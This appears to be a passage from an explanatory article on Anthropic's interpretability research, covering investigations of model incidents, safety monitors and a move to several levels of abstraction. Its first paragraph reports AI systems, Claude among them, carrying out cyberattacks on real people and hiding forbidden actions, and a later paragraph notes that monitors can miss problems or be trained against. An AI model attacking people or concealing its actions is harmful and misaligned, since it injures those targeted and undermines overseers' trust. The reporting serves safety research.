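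Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was thinking when it acted and what in the situation influenced it. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability, and the team has contributed to several such investigations. It also hopes to predict how training will shape a model's later behaviour.

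These uses don't require a complete list of features. An investigator can learn a lot from finding one factor that contributed to an incident, and a monitor is useful if it catches some problems that other checks miss. But if the monitor finds nothing, the model may still be unsafe. A monitor could also become less reliable if developers trained models to satisfy it, as the reader of Gao's post feared.

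Anthropic still plans to do basic research on how models think and generalise, which was part of its earlier aim. But the team now studies this at several levels of abstraction, rather than mainly by breaking a model down into its smallest interpretable parts. In 2023 Olah expected researchers to build higher-level descriptions on a solid account of features and circuits. Anthropic is now working on those descriptions before that account is complete.
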